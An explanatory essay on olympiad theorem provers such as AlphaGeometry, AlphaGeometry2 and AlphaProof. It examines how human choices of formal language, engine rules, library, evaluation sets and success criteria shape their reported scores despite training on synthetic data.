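# Theorem provers trained on synthetic data and tuned on human competition problems

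## What are these provers, and where can human judgement enter them?

An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of a given mathematical statement. Researchers have worked on such programs since the 1950s, and for most of that time they wrote the rules and search strategies themselves. Many recent provers also use a language model, a neural network that learns to continue text, to suggest steps. Some of these models learn mostly from machine-generated theorems and proofs. AlphaGeometry uses such a model (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*), and so does AlphaProof (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). So do many other provers whose developers report scores on miniF2F, a benchmark of school and olympiad problems in formal language.

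The phrase "without human demonstrations" refers to the proofs in a prover's training data. People can also shape the prover in other ways, and understanding how requires knowing its parts.

### A proof that a machine can check

A formal proof is a proof in a language so strict that a program can check every step. Take the fact that any whole number times an even number is even. On paper the argument is short: if b is even, then b = k + k for some k, so a × b = a × k + a × k, which is again a number added to itself. In Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft, the theorem and its proof can look like this:

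```
theorem even_product (a b : ℕ) (hb : Even b) : Even (a * b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hb
  use a * k
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The example is adapted from the introduction to *Mathematics in Lean*, a textbook. The top line is the statement to be proved, that a * b is even if a and b are natural numbers and b is even. The assumption that b is even is named hb. Each line below the statement is a tactic, a command that advances the proof by one step. The `obtain` line unpacks the assumption into a number k and the fact that b = k + k. The `use` line gives a * k as the number whose double is a * b. Then `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces b with k + k in the goal, and `ring` finishes the proof with ordinary algebra. After each tactic, Lean displays the known facts and the remaining goals.

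Lean uses tactics to build a proof term, a data structure that encodes the argument from the axioms to the conclusion. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks this term and accepts or rejects it, so nobody has to trust the tactics. According to *Tactic Proofs*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, the worst outcome of a bug in a tactic is a confusing error message. This suits machine learning well, because a neural network can guess wildly and the kernel will reject the guesses that fail.

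An accepted proof guarantees that the statement follows from the axioms and definitions used. The Lean manual stresses that this is separate from whether the statement means what its author intended, which the kernel does not check. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) gives the example of integer multiplication. If the proof assistant's definition doesn't match integer multiplication, a correct proof about products is about a different operation.

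The guarantee also depends on the kernel's code. Ramana Kumar found that a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of False, and therefore of any theorem. The developers fixed the bug on 28 July 2026, in version 4.32.2 of Lean (2026). Nanoda, an independent kernel, did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that an attacker could exploit it together with an unrelated bug in nanoda. Partly for this reason, Lean (2026) hosts a public arena of rival kernels, where a disagreement between two of them exposes a fault. The manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends stricter checks for them. For contest problems, though, a mistake in the formal statement is probably a more likely source of error.

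### The library, the engine and the language model

The word `Even` in the example comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions, theorems and proofs. In *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang (2026) counts about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in the library as of August 2026, many of them generated by software. About 770 people had contributed, and 28 maintainers decide what goes in. A proof can be much shorter when Mathlib already contains the fact it needs. ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin, gives a six-line proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, then shows how a search command finds the relevant fact in Mathlib and completes the proof in one line. A prover that works in Lean can use the same shortcuts, but only where someone has added them to the library.

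Geometry provers often rely instead on a symbolic engine, a program that derives every fact it can from the premises using fixed rules that people wrote. A rule has the form "if P₁, …, Pₖ all hold, then Q holds." For example, if two lines are both perpendicular to a third, they are parallel. The engine keeps applying its rules until it reaches the desired conclusion or can derive no new facts.

Such an engine cannot add anything to the figure. Suppose a triangle has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to show that the angles at B and C are equal. If D is the midpoint of BC, the triangles ABD and ACD have matching sides, so the angles match too. D is an auxiliary construction, an object that the problem does not mention but that a proof may need. The step `use a * k` in the Lean proof is of the same kind. Infinitely many expressions could replace `a * k`, and no mechanical rule lists the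 useful ones. Trinh and colleagues treat both cases as one difficulty, the need to bring in a term from outside the problem, which gives the search infinitely many branches.

The language model's main job is to propose steps. In geometry, the deduction engine runs first. If it gets stuck, the model proposes one new point or line and the engine runs again on the larger figure. This loop continues until the engine reaches the conclusion or a limit stops it. In Lean, the model reads the current goals and proposes tactics, Lean executes them, and a search program selects which of the resulting states to pursue.

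### Training without human proofs

Formal proofs by people are scarce, especially in geometry, and developers have found two ways round the shortage.

One way to make synthetic training data is to generate theorems from random premises. A program draws a random figure by picking constructions from a list, and the symbolic engine derives everything that follows. The program then picks one of the derived facts and traces back through the deductions to find the smallest set of premises needed to prove it, which gives a theorem with its proof. Some of these premises may be needed for the proof but not to state the conclusion, and the program moves them from the problem into the proof. In an example from Trinh and colleagues, the conclusion is that the line HA is perpendicular to BC. Points D and E aren't needed to construct either line, but the proof uses them, so they become auxiliary constructions.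 A model that trains on many such cases learns to propose points of its own.

The other way is expert iteration, in which the prover learns from its own successes. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) describe one version in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*. They start with a base model θ₀ and a set of formal statements, with no proofs required. In round k, the current model θₖ attempts every statement. The search examines up to 512 goals per attempt and samples eight tactics for each. The researchers pool the successful searches with those from earlier rounds and train θ₀ afresh on the pool to get θₖ₊₁. Goals that the search visited but did not prove serve as negative examples for a part of the model that estimates the length of the remaining proof.

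The training loop keeps improving the prover only if the stock contains statements at every level of difficulty. A prover given only statements far beyond its ability learns nothing, unlike a program that learns Go by playing against itself and so always has an opponent of its own strength. Somebody therefore has to supply statements of graded difficulty. Polu and colleagues produced theirs partly with a program that generates inequalities and partly by hand. OpenAI, where most of them worked, described the goal as generalizing to "the set of problems we care about".

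Expert iteration is a simple method related to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to favour those that earn reward. For AlphaProof, an action is a Lean tactic, and an attempt ends with a proof or a timeout.

"Without human proofs" fits this second route less well. The statements in the loop come without proofs, but the model that first attempts them has already been trained on many human proofs. Polu and colleagues trained their starting model on proof steps from Mathlib and mixed those steps into the data of every later round. AlphaProof was also trained on Mathlib proofs before its reinforcement learning began.

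### Why olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), each participating country except the host is expected to propose up to six new problems, a committee draws up a shortlist, and a jury of team leaders chooses from it. The contest has two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and four and a half hours to solve them. Human markers award up to seven points per problem, using marking schemes that the jury approves. Prizes normally go to at most half of the contestants, so the mark needed for a gold medal depends on how the others did. In Shanghai in July 2026, the gold mark was 29 out of 42, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), and 666 students competed in 117 teams, according to the MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026).

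The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) also runs the Putnam competition for undergraduates in North America. Students spend six hours on twelve problems, in two sittings on the first Saturday of December (*Putnam Archive*). The competition is so hard that half of the 4,335 students who took part in December 2025 scored 2 points or fewer out of 120 (MAA, *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, 2026).

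Researchers build provers for IMO problems partly because the problems need little theory, not even calculus, yet most people who try them fail. Daniel Selsam, a founder of a project to win IMO gold with an AI system, called them "the hardest class of problems that smart people can be taught to solve" in Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold*. People can also agree fairly easily on whether a proof is right, which an OpenAI researcher gave Scientific American as the reason for testing AI on mathematics. The contest provides new problems every year, with human scores for comparison. By 2024 it had become a widely recognised "grand challenge in machine learning", according to Google DeepMind (2024), the company behind AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof.

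Contest problems are an odd sample of mathematics. People chose each one because they liked it and because a strong student can find a proof in an afternoon. Hubert and colleagues concede that the competitions are not open-ended in the way research is.

### Four points of influence

People can influence a prover through its training examples, its formal language and library, the design choices they make based on results, and the rule for what counts as success.

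Most people who ask whether a system learned from humans are thinking of its training examples. These may include proofs written by people, only statements written by people, or neither.

The formal language and library determine what a prover can express and which steps are easy. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) reports that many of Mathlib's contributors had a background in pure mathematics, which significantly influenced what the library contains. Contests can influence its contents too. Quanta Magazine reported that in 2020 Mathlib covered most of what a mathematics student learns in two years but had elementary gaps that mattered for the IMO, and that Selsam's team planned to fill them so that Lean could express all the questions. How a problem is written in Lean also leaves room for influence, and *IMO Lean formalization conventions* warns of potential bias if each entrant in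 a competition writes its own Lean version of the problems.

Developers usually divide their problems into a training set, from which the model learns, a development (or validation) set, whose results they watch while they choose the design and settings, and a test set for the final score. Polu and colleagues, for example, decided when to stop one stage of training by watching results on a held-out part of Mathlib. MiniF2F has 244 problems for validation and 244 for testing. A development problem can affect a model that never trains on it, because developers use the results to decide which model to keep. The same happens with a test set if developers look at it and then change something.

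The rule for success covers time limits, partial credit and the number of attempts. The IMO Grand Challenge, which Selsam helped to found, proposed that a proof should count only if the Lean kernel can check it within ten minutes, with no partial credit. It also proposed giving the AI the same time as a human contestant but unlimited computing power. Developers of Lean provers more often report pass@k, the share of problems that the prover solves in at least one of k attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.1, that is 10% for one attempt, 57% for eight and 97% for 32. The size of each attempt also matters, since a single one could try 4,096 tactics with the settings that Polu and colleagues used.

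Suppose a team trains a geometry prover on ten million theorems generated from random premises, without using any human proofs or problems. The engine has rules for points, lines and angles but none for circles. The team tests the prover on a development set of 40 olympiad problems, finds that 15 involve circles, adds rules for circles and generates the data again. The new theorems are full of circles, and the model learns to draw them because of 15 problems it never trained on.

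Next the team trains twelve versions with different settings and keeps the one that solves the most of the 40 problems. Some of the winner's lead may be real, perhaps because its data happened to contain more tangent lines, which olympiad authors like to use. Some of it will be luck. If every version had an independent, even chance on each problem, each would solve 20 on average, with a standard deviation of √(40 × ½ × ½) ≈ 3.2, and the best of the twelve would still solve about 25. Those five extra problems are a selection effect and would disappear on a fresh set, while the tilt towards tangents would remain.

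Finally, suppose the team counts a problem as solved only if the proof arrives within four and a half hours, because that is how long students get. The team then discards a version that solves more problems but needs a day for each, and keeps a faster one. Although the remaining prover was never trained on a human proof, a team that preferred other problems and set a longer time limit could have started from the same random generator and ended up with a noticeably different prover.

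How much of the real provers' ability comes from human choices of this kind? Are their scores, and the claim that they learn without human knowledge, still valid once we account for those choices?

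## How did olympiad geometry problems shape AlphaGeometry and AlphaGeometry2?

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in January 2024, is close to the imagined prover in the example above. Trinh and colleagues ran their theorem generator on 100,000 parallel processes for 72 hours. It sampled nearly a billion random sets of premises and produced about 500 million proofs. Removing duplicates left 100 million, about nine million of which include an auxiliary construction. The team used no human problems as starting points, and the generator picked constructions uniformly at random.

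A language model with 151 million parameters, small even for 2024, learned from this data alone. It trained first on all 100 million proofs, then again on the nine million with auxiliary constructions. Without the first stage, AlphaGeometry solved 21 of its 30 test problems instead of 25. Training on ordinary deduction helps even though the symbolic engine does all of it during a proof search, because whether a new point is useful depends on what the engine can do with it.

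AlphaGeometry uses beam search to run its loop of model and engine on many figures at once. In each round, the model proposes 32 constructions for each figure. If no proof is found, the program keeps the 512 figures (the beam size) with the constructions to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repeats the process for up to 16 rounds. The test set, IMO-AG-30, consists of 30 geometry statements that the team translated from IMO problems of 2000 to 2022.

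### What people fixed in advance

AlphaGeometry's generator picks actions uniformly at random from a list that people wrote. The list includes elementary actions, such as placing a point on a line, and composite ones, such as constructing a triangle's centroid (where its medians meet) or an excentre (the centre of a circle that touches one side and the extensions of the other two). A generator limited to bare points and lines would need several specific steps to construct an excentre, and would rarely pick them all by chance. Trinh and colleagues report that their generator rediscovered some fairly complex known theorems, which they attribute to the composite actions. Geometers named these points because they have interesting properties, and olympiad authors use them for the same reason.

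Later designers made similar choices. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes Seed-Geometry, a system that builds figures from ruler-and-compass steps but combines some long sequences of steps into single actions. One of these actions constructs the isogonal conjugate of a point, a kind of mirror image with respect to a triangle. The designers did this to shorten descriptions, but it also lets the system construct some advanced objects in one step.

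People also chose the rules of AlphaGeometry's engine. Its older half is a "deductive database" of geometric rules that Shang-Ching Chou and colleagues published in 2000. This half alone proves 7 of the 30 test problems. Trinh and colleagues added a second half for algebra because olympiad proofs often need long chains of equal angles, ratios or distances. The program gives each line a variable for its direction, so an equality between two angles becomes a linear equation of the form a − b = c − d. For ratios, the variables are logarithms of lengths, which turn quotients into differences. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, then finds the equalities that follow. For example, a − b = b − c means that a + c = 2b, and d − c = a − d means that a + c = 2d, so b = d. Adding algebra raised the score from 7 to 14 before any learning took place.

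The formal language came from earlier geometry software and cannot express geometric inequalities or combinatorial geometry. Trinh and colleagues knew of a more expressive language but used this simpler one, which was "sufficient to describe problems in IMO-AG-30" and worked well with the engine. IMO-AG-30, in turn, contains only problems that such a language can express, about three quarters of the non-combinatorial geometry problems from those years. The language and the test set therefore match because of how they were chosen. The team also remarked that a longer list of construction actions would make the synthetic data more varied and improve coverage of the test set.

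In *Automatically Building Diagrams for Olympiad Geometry Problems* (2020), Krueger, Han and Selsam observe that olympiad geometry has no mathematical description. It is "defined empirically", as the problems that olympiads select. A team that wants to solve such problems has to look at old ones to find out what they are like, so the AlphaGeometry and AlphaGeometry2 teams could hardly have ignored past contests altogether.

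Outside programmers who later rewrote AlphaGeometry's engine found more human choices in its code. *Newclid* (Sicca, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports that the engine applies some deduction rules that appear only in the program code, not in the text file that holds the others. The engine could not represent the length of a segment, use the Pythagorean theorem, or answer a question about the third angle of a triangle given the other two. Sicca, Xia and colleagues conclude that AlphaGeometry "overfits" on olympiad geometry compared with plane geometry in general. The word usually describes a model fitted too closely to its training data, but here the narrowness lies in the hand-built engine, which can help to solve hard contest problems but not some schoolbook ones. Trinh and colleagues had written that both halves of the engine are deterministic and so "do not require any design choices in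 their implementation", which may be true of how the engine applies its rules but not of which rules it contains.

There is good evidence that the team did not adjust the learned part of AlphaGeometry to the test problems. They report that they did not tune hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, and instead used round numbers or their software library's defaults. They had the model propose 32 constructions at a time because no more would fit in the graphics card's memory. They also searched the 100 million synthetic theorems for those in IMO-AG-30 and found none, although they did find nearly 20 problems from another collection of mostly easier ones. Most of the synthetic theorems lacked the symmetry that people like in a geometry problem.

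AlphaGeometry's score was not very sensitive to its settings. It still solved 21 problems, only four fewer, with a fifth of the training data, with a beam of 8 instead of 512, or with a search depth of 2 instead of 16. If changes this large lowered the score so little, careful tuning probably could not have raised it much. Olympiad problems influenced AlphaGeometry mainly through its language, its actions and its engine.

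### AlphaGeometry2 and 25 years of IMO problems

The influence of olympiad problems is much easier to see in AlphaGeometry2. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) translated the 45 geometry problems set at the IMO from 2000 to 2024 into 50 formal statements, the IMO-AG-50 set, splitting some problems in two. The original AlphaGeometry's language could express 66% of the problems. That language had nine predicates, or fixed forms of statement, such as `cyclic a b c d`, which means that the four points lie on one circle.

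Each extension of the language matches a kind of problem the old language could not handle. Some IMO problems ask for the size of an angle, so AlphaGeometry2 has predicates for "find the angle" and "find the ratio". Three more predicates express linear equations between several angles or distances. AlphaGeometry2 also adds a syntax with 11 cases for locus problems, which ask what happens to one object as another moves. The old language defined each point by at most two conditions, so that a program could draw the figure one point at a time. AlphaGeometry2 accepts further conditions, such as that the incentre I of a triangle ABC is twice as far from A as from B. Together these changes raised coverage to 88%. The remaining 12% involve solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations or an arbitrary number of points.

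The published evidence does not show whether the team added the predicates for linear equations before the 2024 contest, at which AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Chervonyi and colleagues give no date for the change in their account of the language. They mention the contest problem, which asks for a proof that ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°, as one that the old language could not express. But Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, point out that the goal becomes a simple equality if one uses full angles, which measure the turn from one line to another and ignore multiples of 180°. Reversing a full angle changes its sign, so ∠YPX = −∠XPY, and the goal reduces to ∠KIL = ∠XPY. AlphaGeometry's original predicate for equal angles can express that, so the team could have entered the problem with or without the new predicates.

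The extensions also changed what the model learned. Chervonyi and colleagues still started from random figures and avoided using human problems as seeds, which they say eliminates the risk of contamination. But their generator now tracked which points move when others do, and used this to produce locus theorems, a type missing from AlphaGeometry's data. They also doubled the size of the random figures and rebalanced the data so that half of the theorems needed auxiliary constructions, up from 9%.

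Chervonyi and colleagues also used IMO problems to measure progress during training. One of their three evaluation sets, "imo_eval", held IMO problems from 2000 to 2024 that AlphaGeometry had already solved, with full proofs that were presumably its own and not human solutions. The team measured the model's perplexity loss on these proofs, which falls as the model gives higher probability to each next piece of the text. They treated this loss as a proxy. Their "main downstream metric" was the share of IMO problems solved, "just like in AG1" (AlphaGeometry). This slightly qualifies the earlier report of no tuning, because the team was already judging its work by IMO problems in 2024, though it may not have searched for good settings.

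For AlphaGeometry2 it did compare settings, and on the same 50 statements. The researchers began with a beam of 512, a depth of 4 and 32 samples per figure, and varied one number at a time. A beam of 128 with the same depth and number of samples came out as the best configuration for a single search, which solved 38 problems. IMO problems also decided several other comparisons:

- Models with a small specialised vocabulary did as well as models with the large vocabulary of Gemini, Google's general language model.
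- Training on theorems in English worked as well as training on the formal language.
- A model with earlier training on mathematics did no better alone, and neither did one that could see the diagram. Both proposed somewhat different points from the other models, though, and improved the results of a group of searches that share the facts they prove.

The full system, which runs such a group, solved 42. Chervonyi and colleagues also used 25 IMO problems to test the new engine's speed and 44 to test their automatic diagram builder.

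Choosing the search settings this way probably did not inflate the score much. Larger beams and more samples solved no further problems, so choosing 128 over 512 only saved computing time. Running a group of searches also differs from keeping the luckiest of twelve versions, as the imagined team did, because a group solves a problem whenever any of its members does, and this remains an advantage on new problems. Extending the language and the engine probably inflated the score more, because the actual team did so to suit problems that it then counted in the score.

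### The choice of denominator

On IMO-AG-30, AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 problems (83%) and AlphaGeometry2 solved all 30. On IMO-AG-50, AlphaGeometry solved 27 of the 50 (54%) and AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 (84%). AlphaGeometry's 83% and AlphaGeometry2's 84% are not comparable, because IMO-AG-30 leaves out the problems that AlphaGeometry's language cannot express, while IMO-AG-50 counts them as failures.

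AlphaGeometry's language could not express 9 to 11 of the 15 extra problems that AlphaGeometry2 solved. The old language covers 33 of the 50 problems and the new one covers 44, a gain of 11. AlphaGeometry2 failed on two of its 44, and the range depends on how many of those failures were among the 11 new problems. So between 60% and 73% of the improvement required a larger language, which people designed and then measured against these same problems. AlphaGeometry2 still had to find the proofs. Among the problems that each system could express, the success rate rose from 82% to 95%.

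The scores of later systems also reflect the limits of the language. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents InternGeometry, which solved 44 of the 50 problems, exactly the 44 that AlphaGeometry2's language can express. Seed-Geometry solved 43, and all three systems failed on five problems. According to Zhao and colleagues, most of InternGeometry's failures involve computations that engines of this kind cannot express.

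InternGeometry learns very differently from AlphaGeometry2. It is a general language model with 32 billion parameters that reasons in words and calls a symbolic engine up to 200 times per attempt, with 256 attempts per problem. Its geometry training used only 13,000 examples, compared with 300 million for AlphaGeometry2, though this comparison excludes any mathematics in the general model's earlier training. About 7,000 of the 13,000 came from existing problems in ordinary language. Its designers also built towards the IMO, extending the Newclid engine with a library of theorems that in theory covers the complete solutions of most IMO geometry problems.

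### How much did learning add?

Trinh and colleagues tested several sources of auxiliary constructions with the same engine. Without any constructions, the engine solved 14 of the 30 problems. With suggestions from GPT-4, a general language model, it solved 15. With 18 heuristics that Chou and colleagues had written, it solved 18 problems, using 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computing power. A typical heuristic is to extend AO beyond O by the same length when OA and OB are equal and perpendicular. With constructions from the trained model, the engine solved 25.

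Sicca and colleagues object that this lead of 23 percentage points shrinks to 6.5 on a larger set of 231 problems. But the heuristics already solved 92.2% of that set, and the trained model solved most of the rest. A more serious objection to the case for learning is that other methods without a trained model outperformed the ones Trinh and colleagues had tested.

One of these is Wu's method, which Wu Wen-tsün published in 1978. It translates the premises and the conclusion into polynomial equations in the coordinates of the points, then divides the conclusion's polynomial by those of the premises. A remainder of zero proves the theorem, except for degenerate figures. Suppose that AB is a diameter of a circle and P is another point on the circle, and we want to prove that PA and PB are perpendicular. Let A be (−r, 0), B be (r, 0) and P be (x, y). The premise is x² + y² − r² = 0. The lines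 are perpendicular if (x + r)(x − r) + y² = 0. Multiplying this out gives the same polynomial as the premise, so the remainder is zero. The usual school proof draws the radius to P, but the algebra needs no auxiliary construction.

Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems when they gave an existing program up to 48 hours for each. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) used it to solve 15 on a laptop, 14 of them within five seconds each, although they could not translate four of the problems for their software. AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of those 15. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21, without any learning. Trinh and colleagues had set computer algebra aside partly because its proofs are unreadable and its methods are unlike human reasoning. Those are reasonable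 grounds for preferring another approach, but they also reflect a human preference about what kind of proof is worth finding.

*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an even simpler method did better. Adding random points to each figure and running an improved symbolic engine solved 25 of the 30 problems, as many as AlphaGeometry, with no neural network. The paper's full solver, HAGeo, favours points that show coincidences in the figure's numerical coordinates, such as a point where three lines meet or a midpoint that lies on a circle. With up to 4,096 attempts per problem, it solved 28.

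Their engine accounts for much of the result. It runs about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and can reason about two points that turn out to be the same, so it can try many more constructions and deduce more from each. The result shows that on IMO-AG-30 a better engine and a lot of guessing can do as well as a trained model. It does not show that AlphaGeometry's model learned nothing, since that model beat hand-written heuristics when both used the same engine.

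Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in AlphaGeometry's published proof of Problem 1 from the 2020 IMO. One step assumes without proof that three points lie on a line, so they count AlphaGeometry's score as 24. No small independent kernel like Lean's checks AlphaGeometry's proofs, so a bug in the engine can let a bad proof through. Duan and colleagues asked an IMO gold medallist to check their own solver's proofs by hand.

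They then compiled 409 olympiad problems with difficulty ratings from users of a mathematics platform. HAGeo solved 64% of these with 2,048 attempts per problem, compared with 50% for random points and 43% for AlphaGeometry. The comparison disadvantages AlphaGeometry because the researchers cut its beam from 512 to 16 to fit the time limit on their machine. Even so, random points did better than AlphaGeometry only on the easier problems. On the 136 problems rated at least 4 out of 7, random points and AlphaGeometry each solved 15, while HAGeo solved 35. Guessing seems to become less effective as problems get harder, and at that level HAGeo's human knowledge about promising points helped more than AlphaGeometry's training, at least with so small a beam.

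TongGeometry, by Zhang and colleagues, used 196 olympiad problems as "guiding statistics" to direct its search for new theorems. Chervonyi and colleagues contrast this guidance with the random seeds they used for AlphaGeometry2. TongGeometry's search found 6.7 billion theorems that need auxiliary constructions, 4.1 billion of them symmetric, as olympiad authors prefer. Its engine alone solved 18 of the 30 benchmark problems. Adding a trained model that proposes constructions raised this to 28, and adding another that estimates how many steps remain raised it to 30. AlphaGeometry2 also solved all 30, so the benchmark is too easy to show whether the human guidance helped.

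Zhang and colleagues report a second test, on 225 statements, in which TongGeometry solved 81% and AlphaGeometry 45%. They drew these statements from the same pool of problems that had supplied the guiding statistics. None of the statements appeared in TongGeometry's training data, but the pool had influenced which theorems were included, and this may explain some of TongGeometry's lead.

| Method | Source of auxiliary constructions | IMO-AG-30 | IMO-AG-50 | Reported by |
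|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine | None | 14 | 14 | Chervonyi and colleagues |
| Wu's method | None | 15 | – | Sinha and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with heuristics | Hand-written rules | 18 | – | Trinh and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry | Model trained on random theorems | 25 | 27 | Chervonyi and colleagues |
| HAGeo's engine with random points | Chance | 25 | – | Duan and colleagues |
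| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | Model trained on random theorems | 27 | – | Sinha and colleagues |
| HAGeo | Numerical heuristics and chance | 28 | – | Duan and colleagues |
| TongGeometry | Models trained on human-guided theorems | 30 | – | Zhang and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Several models trained on random theorems | 30 | 42 | Chervonyi and colleagues |
| Seed-Geometry | Trained model | – | 43 | Zhao and colleagues |
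| InternGeometry | General language model with extra training | – | 44 | Zhao and colleagues |

The best evidence for learning comes from the 50-problem set. AlphaGeometry2's engine alone solves 16 of these problems. With a language model trained for only 250 steps, on 64,000 examples, it solves 27, which is AlphaGeometry's final score. With a fully trained model and a single search, it solves 38. Half of the gain from the model therefore comes almost at the start of training, which fits the success of random points on the easier set. A problem may also have several good constructions. *Euclid-Omni* (2026), which describes another geometry solver, finds that its constructions for IMO-AG-30 problems often differ from AlphaGeometry's and are sometimes fewer. When many different points would work, a search that tries thousands needs only modest guidance. The other 11 problems took far more training.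 To show that this training is unnecessary, random points would have to match the fully trained model's result with the same engine.

Computer algebra has meanwhile returned in a form that addresses the problem of faulty proofs. *MechGeo* (2026) describes a system in which an agent splits a geometry problem into parts, computer algebra software helps with the equations, and Lean checks the result. For Problem 1 of the 2008 IMO, the split replaced 16 quadratic equations in 22 variables with several systems of at most 10 variables each. MechGeo proved all 43 past IMO geometry problems in its test set, but only after experts had repaired 14 of the formal statements. On a separate set of 14 statements from the Lean-IMO-Bench benchmark, it proved 12 and found counterexamples to the other two, which were false because they lacked an assumption that excludes degenerate figures.

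## What human material and human choices went into AlphaProof?

AlphaGeometry could make its own theorems because any random figure contains facts to prove. AlphaProof has no such generator for algebra, number theory and combinatorics (counting and arranging), so it learns from problems that people wrote. People also supplied the library and a first set of proofs to imitate, though AlphaProof found most of the proofs it learned from. When Google DeepMind presented it in July 2024, Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) described it as teaching itself by trial and error, "without human intervention", but also reported that the team had first translated a million problem statements from English into Lean.

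The name now covers other work as well. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, describe AlphaProof Code, whose agents wrote over three million lines of Lean proof about the encryption in the messaging app Signal. The older system that Hubert and colleagues describe was for contest problems, and it took in human material at every stage:

| Stage | What people supplied | Amount |
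|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Public code and mathematical text | About 300 billion tokens |
| Fine-tuning | Proof steps from Mathlib | About 300,000 |
| Translation into Lean | Problems in ordinary language | About 1 million |
| Translation into Lean | Expert translations as examples | About 2,500 |
| Translation into Lean | Contest problems for comparing versions | 100 |
| Main reinforcement learning | Starting problems already in Lean | About 3,500 |
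| Main reinforcement learning | Proof steps from Mathlib | 10% of every batch |
| Lean environment | Additional elementary theorems | About 100 |
| Training on a single hard problem | Pairs of a problem and a variant | 791 |

### The starting model

AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters. It proposes tactics and estimates how many steps of the proof remain. Hubert and colleagues first trained it to predict text, going over 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) about 50 times. They removed all Lean code from this text, so at this stage the network could learn mathematical language and programming syntax but not Lean proofs.

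It learned Lean from Mathlib. The team extracted about 300,000 pairs from the library's human proofs, each consisting of a proof state and the tactic that a person used there. These also gave the network its first estimates of length, because a finished proof shows how many steps remained at each point. The whole stage took about 10 TPU-days. (A TPU is a Google AI chip, and a TPU-day is one chip running for a day.)

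The human proofs stayed in use after fine-tuning. During the main reinforcement learning, a tenth of each batch of training examples came from the same 300,000 pairs, and the rest came from AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs. According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, this phase ran for a million steps with 4,096 examples in each, so about 410 million examples came from Mathlib. The network was therefore trained on each human proof step nearly 1,400 times on average, compared with about seven times during fine-tuning. The team reports no version trained without these examples, so nobody outside the team can tell how much they contributed.

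AlphaProof's proofs look very different from Mathlib's. Wieser (2024) announced the first of them in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, an online discussion among Lean users, and several readers were amazed at how ugly they were. Floris van Doorn noticed that one began with induction on the number 12. Induction proves a statement for every whole number, so using it on a single number is pointless, and AlphaProof then solved the whole problem inside the first case. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, took the strange code as a sign of "AlphaZero doing self play against Lean" more than of a model reading human proofs. (AlphaZero is the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself.) The style is suggestive but weak evidence of where the knowledge came from, because a prover could learn from Mathlib which theorems are useful and still write bizarre proofs.

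### A million problems in translation

Problem 2 of the 2020 IMO concerns four real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 whose sum is 1. Contestants had to prove that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1.

For example, if all four numbers are ¼, the left side is 2.5 × ¼ = 0.625. This was one of AlphaProof's test problems, which the team's filters were meant to keep out of training. About a million other problems were translated into Lean and used for training.

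The translator is a fine-tuned version of Gemini. Experts wrote Lean statements for about 2,500 problems, from pre-algebra to IMO level, and for about 50 of them they also explained the translation step by step. Gemini wrote similar explanations for the rest, which brought the number of training examples to about 7,000. The team then had the translator repeatedly translate problems that already had a trusted Lean statement. A version of AlphaProof with little computing power tried to prove that each new statement was equivalent to the trusted one. The team added the translations that passed to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

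The prover thus helped train the translator that supplied its problems. This could widen early differences in the prover's ability across subjects. In a subject where the prover is weak, it will more often fail to confirm a good translation, so the translator will get fewer examples from that subject.

The million problems became about 80 million Lean statements because the team sampled many translations of each problem and repeated the process with improved translators. Many of the statements must be near-copies, and many are wrong. Hubert and colleagues argue that a wrong translation is still a valid exercise, since AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove it. For example, if the translator had written d ≥ 0 instead of d > 0 in the 2020 problem, the statement would be false. With a = 1 and the other numbers 0, the left side equals 1, because Lean defines 0⁰ as 1. If the translator had instead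 required the four numbers to be positive whole numbers, they could not add up to 1, and anything follows from contradictory assumptions. AlphaProof could settle either version quickly but would learn little about inequalities from it.

Translation alone is not enough for problems such as "Find all n such that…", because a prover has nothing to prove until somebody proposes an answer. The team therefore gathered plausible answers along with the questions and inserted them into the statements. This means the data probably supplied part of the solution to these problems.

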